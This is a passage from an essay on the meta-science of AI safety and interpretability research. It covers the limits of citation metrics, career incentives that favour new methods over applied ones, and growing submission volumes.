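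Neither measure would detect what happened to chain-of-thought monitoring. Lanham's idea first appeared in a forum post, which citation databases generally don't cover, and the main papers of 2025 did not cite it. Someone who looked only at citations would see those papers attract attention quickly and conclude that the field had recognised the idea at once. Rediscovery causes the same problem even when the idea first appeared in a paper, because the citations go to the later paper instead. Citations also miss much of the use of standard tools. People who use logistic regression seldom cite whoever invented it, so a method can be widely used and still have a flat citation record.

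Citation measures also need more time than AI safety has had. The citation advantage of the most novel papers took four years to appear, while Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting within two months of its publication.

### What a career rewards

Preferences that are weak at the review stage can have more effect earlier, when researchers decide what to work on. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability research has an incentive gap. A paper can get published for a new method without showing that the method is useful, while researchers who apply a known method to a real problem may hear that their work is "merely engineering". Other parts of machine learning expect a new method to do better on an established benchmark, but interpretability has few tests that everyone accepts.

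If Orgad and colleagues are right, a researcher in 2024 had more to gain from designing another sparse autoencoder than from checking whether a linear probe was already enough. They want papers to name a concrete decision that the findings would help someone make, and to show that the new method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. They would still allow exploratory work, and they give examples of studies that had no immediate use but later led to useful methods.

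This position paper mostly argues that the incentives exist and doesn't measure them. One of its few figures is that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Reviewers will raise the point when a workshop is about it, which suggests that changing what a venue asks for could change what reviewers look for.

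Orgad and colleagues also observe that people outside interpretability rarely adopt its methods, especially when a simpler alternative exists, because using them takes detailed knowledge of a model's internals and special software. Rogers's account of how innovations such as hybrid corn and television spread would predict this. Complexity may help a researcher publish a method but keep other people from using it, so counting papers can mislead us about which methods people use.

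The number of papers competing for attention is growing too. According to *Certification under Cheap Generation*, submissions to ICLR rose from 7,404 in 2024 to 19,814 in 2026. Konan and colleagues note that AI agents have also begun to propose ideas and run experiments themselves.

If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas than to test them, the backlog of untested ideas will probably grow. Stating an idea clearly would then be less likely to get it tested, and researchers would have more reason to start with ideas they can test within a week. That would favour methods like linear probes and inoculation prompts, while ideas like pretraining filters would wait for someone who can pay for the test.
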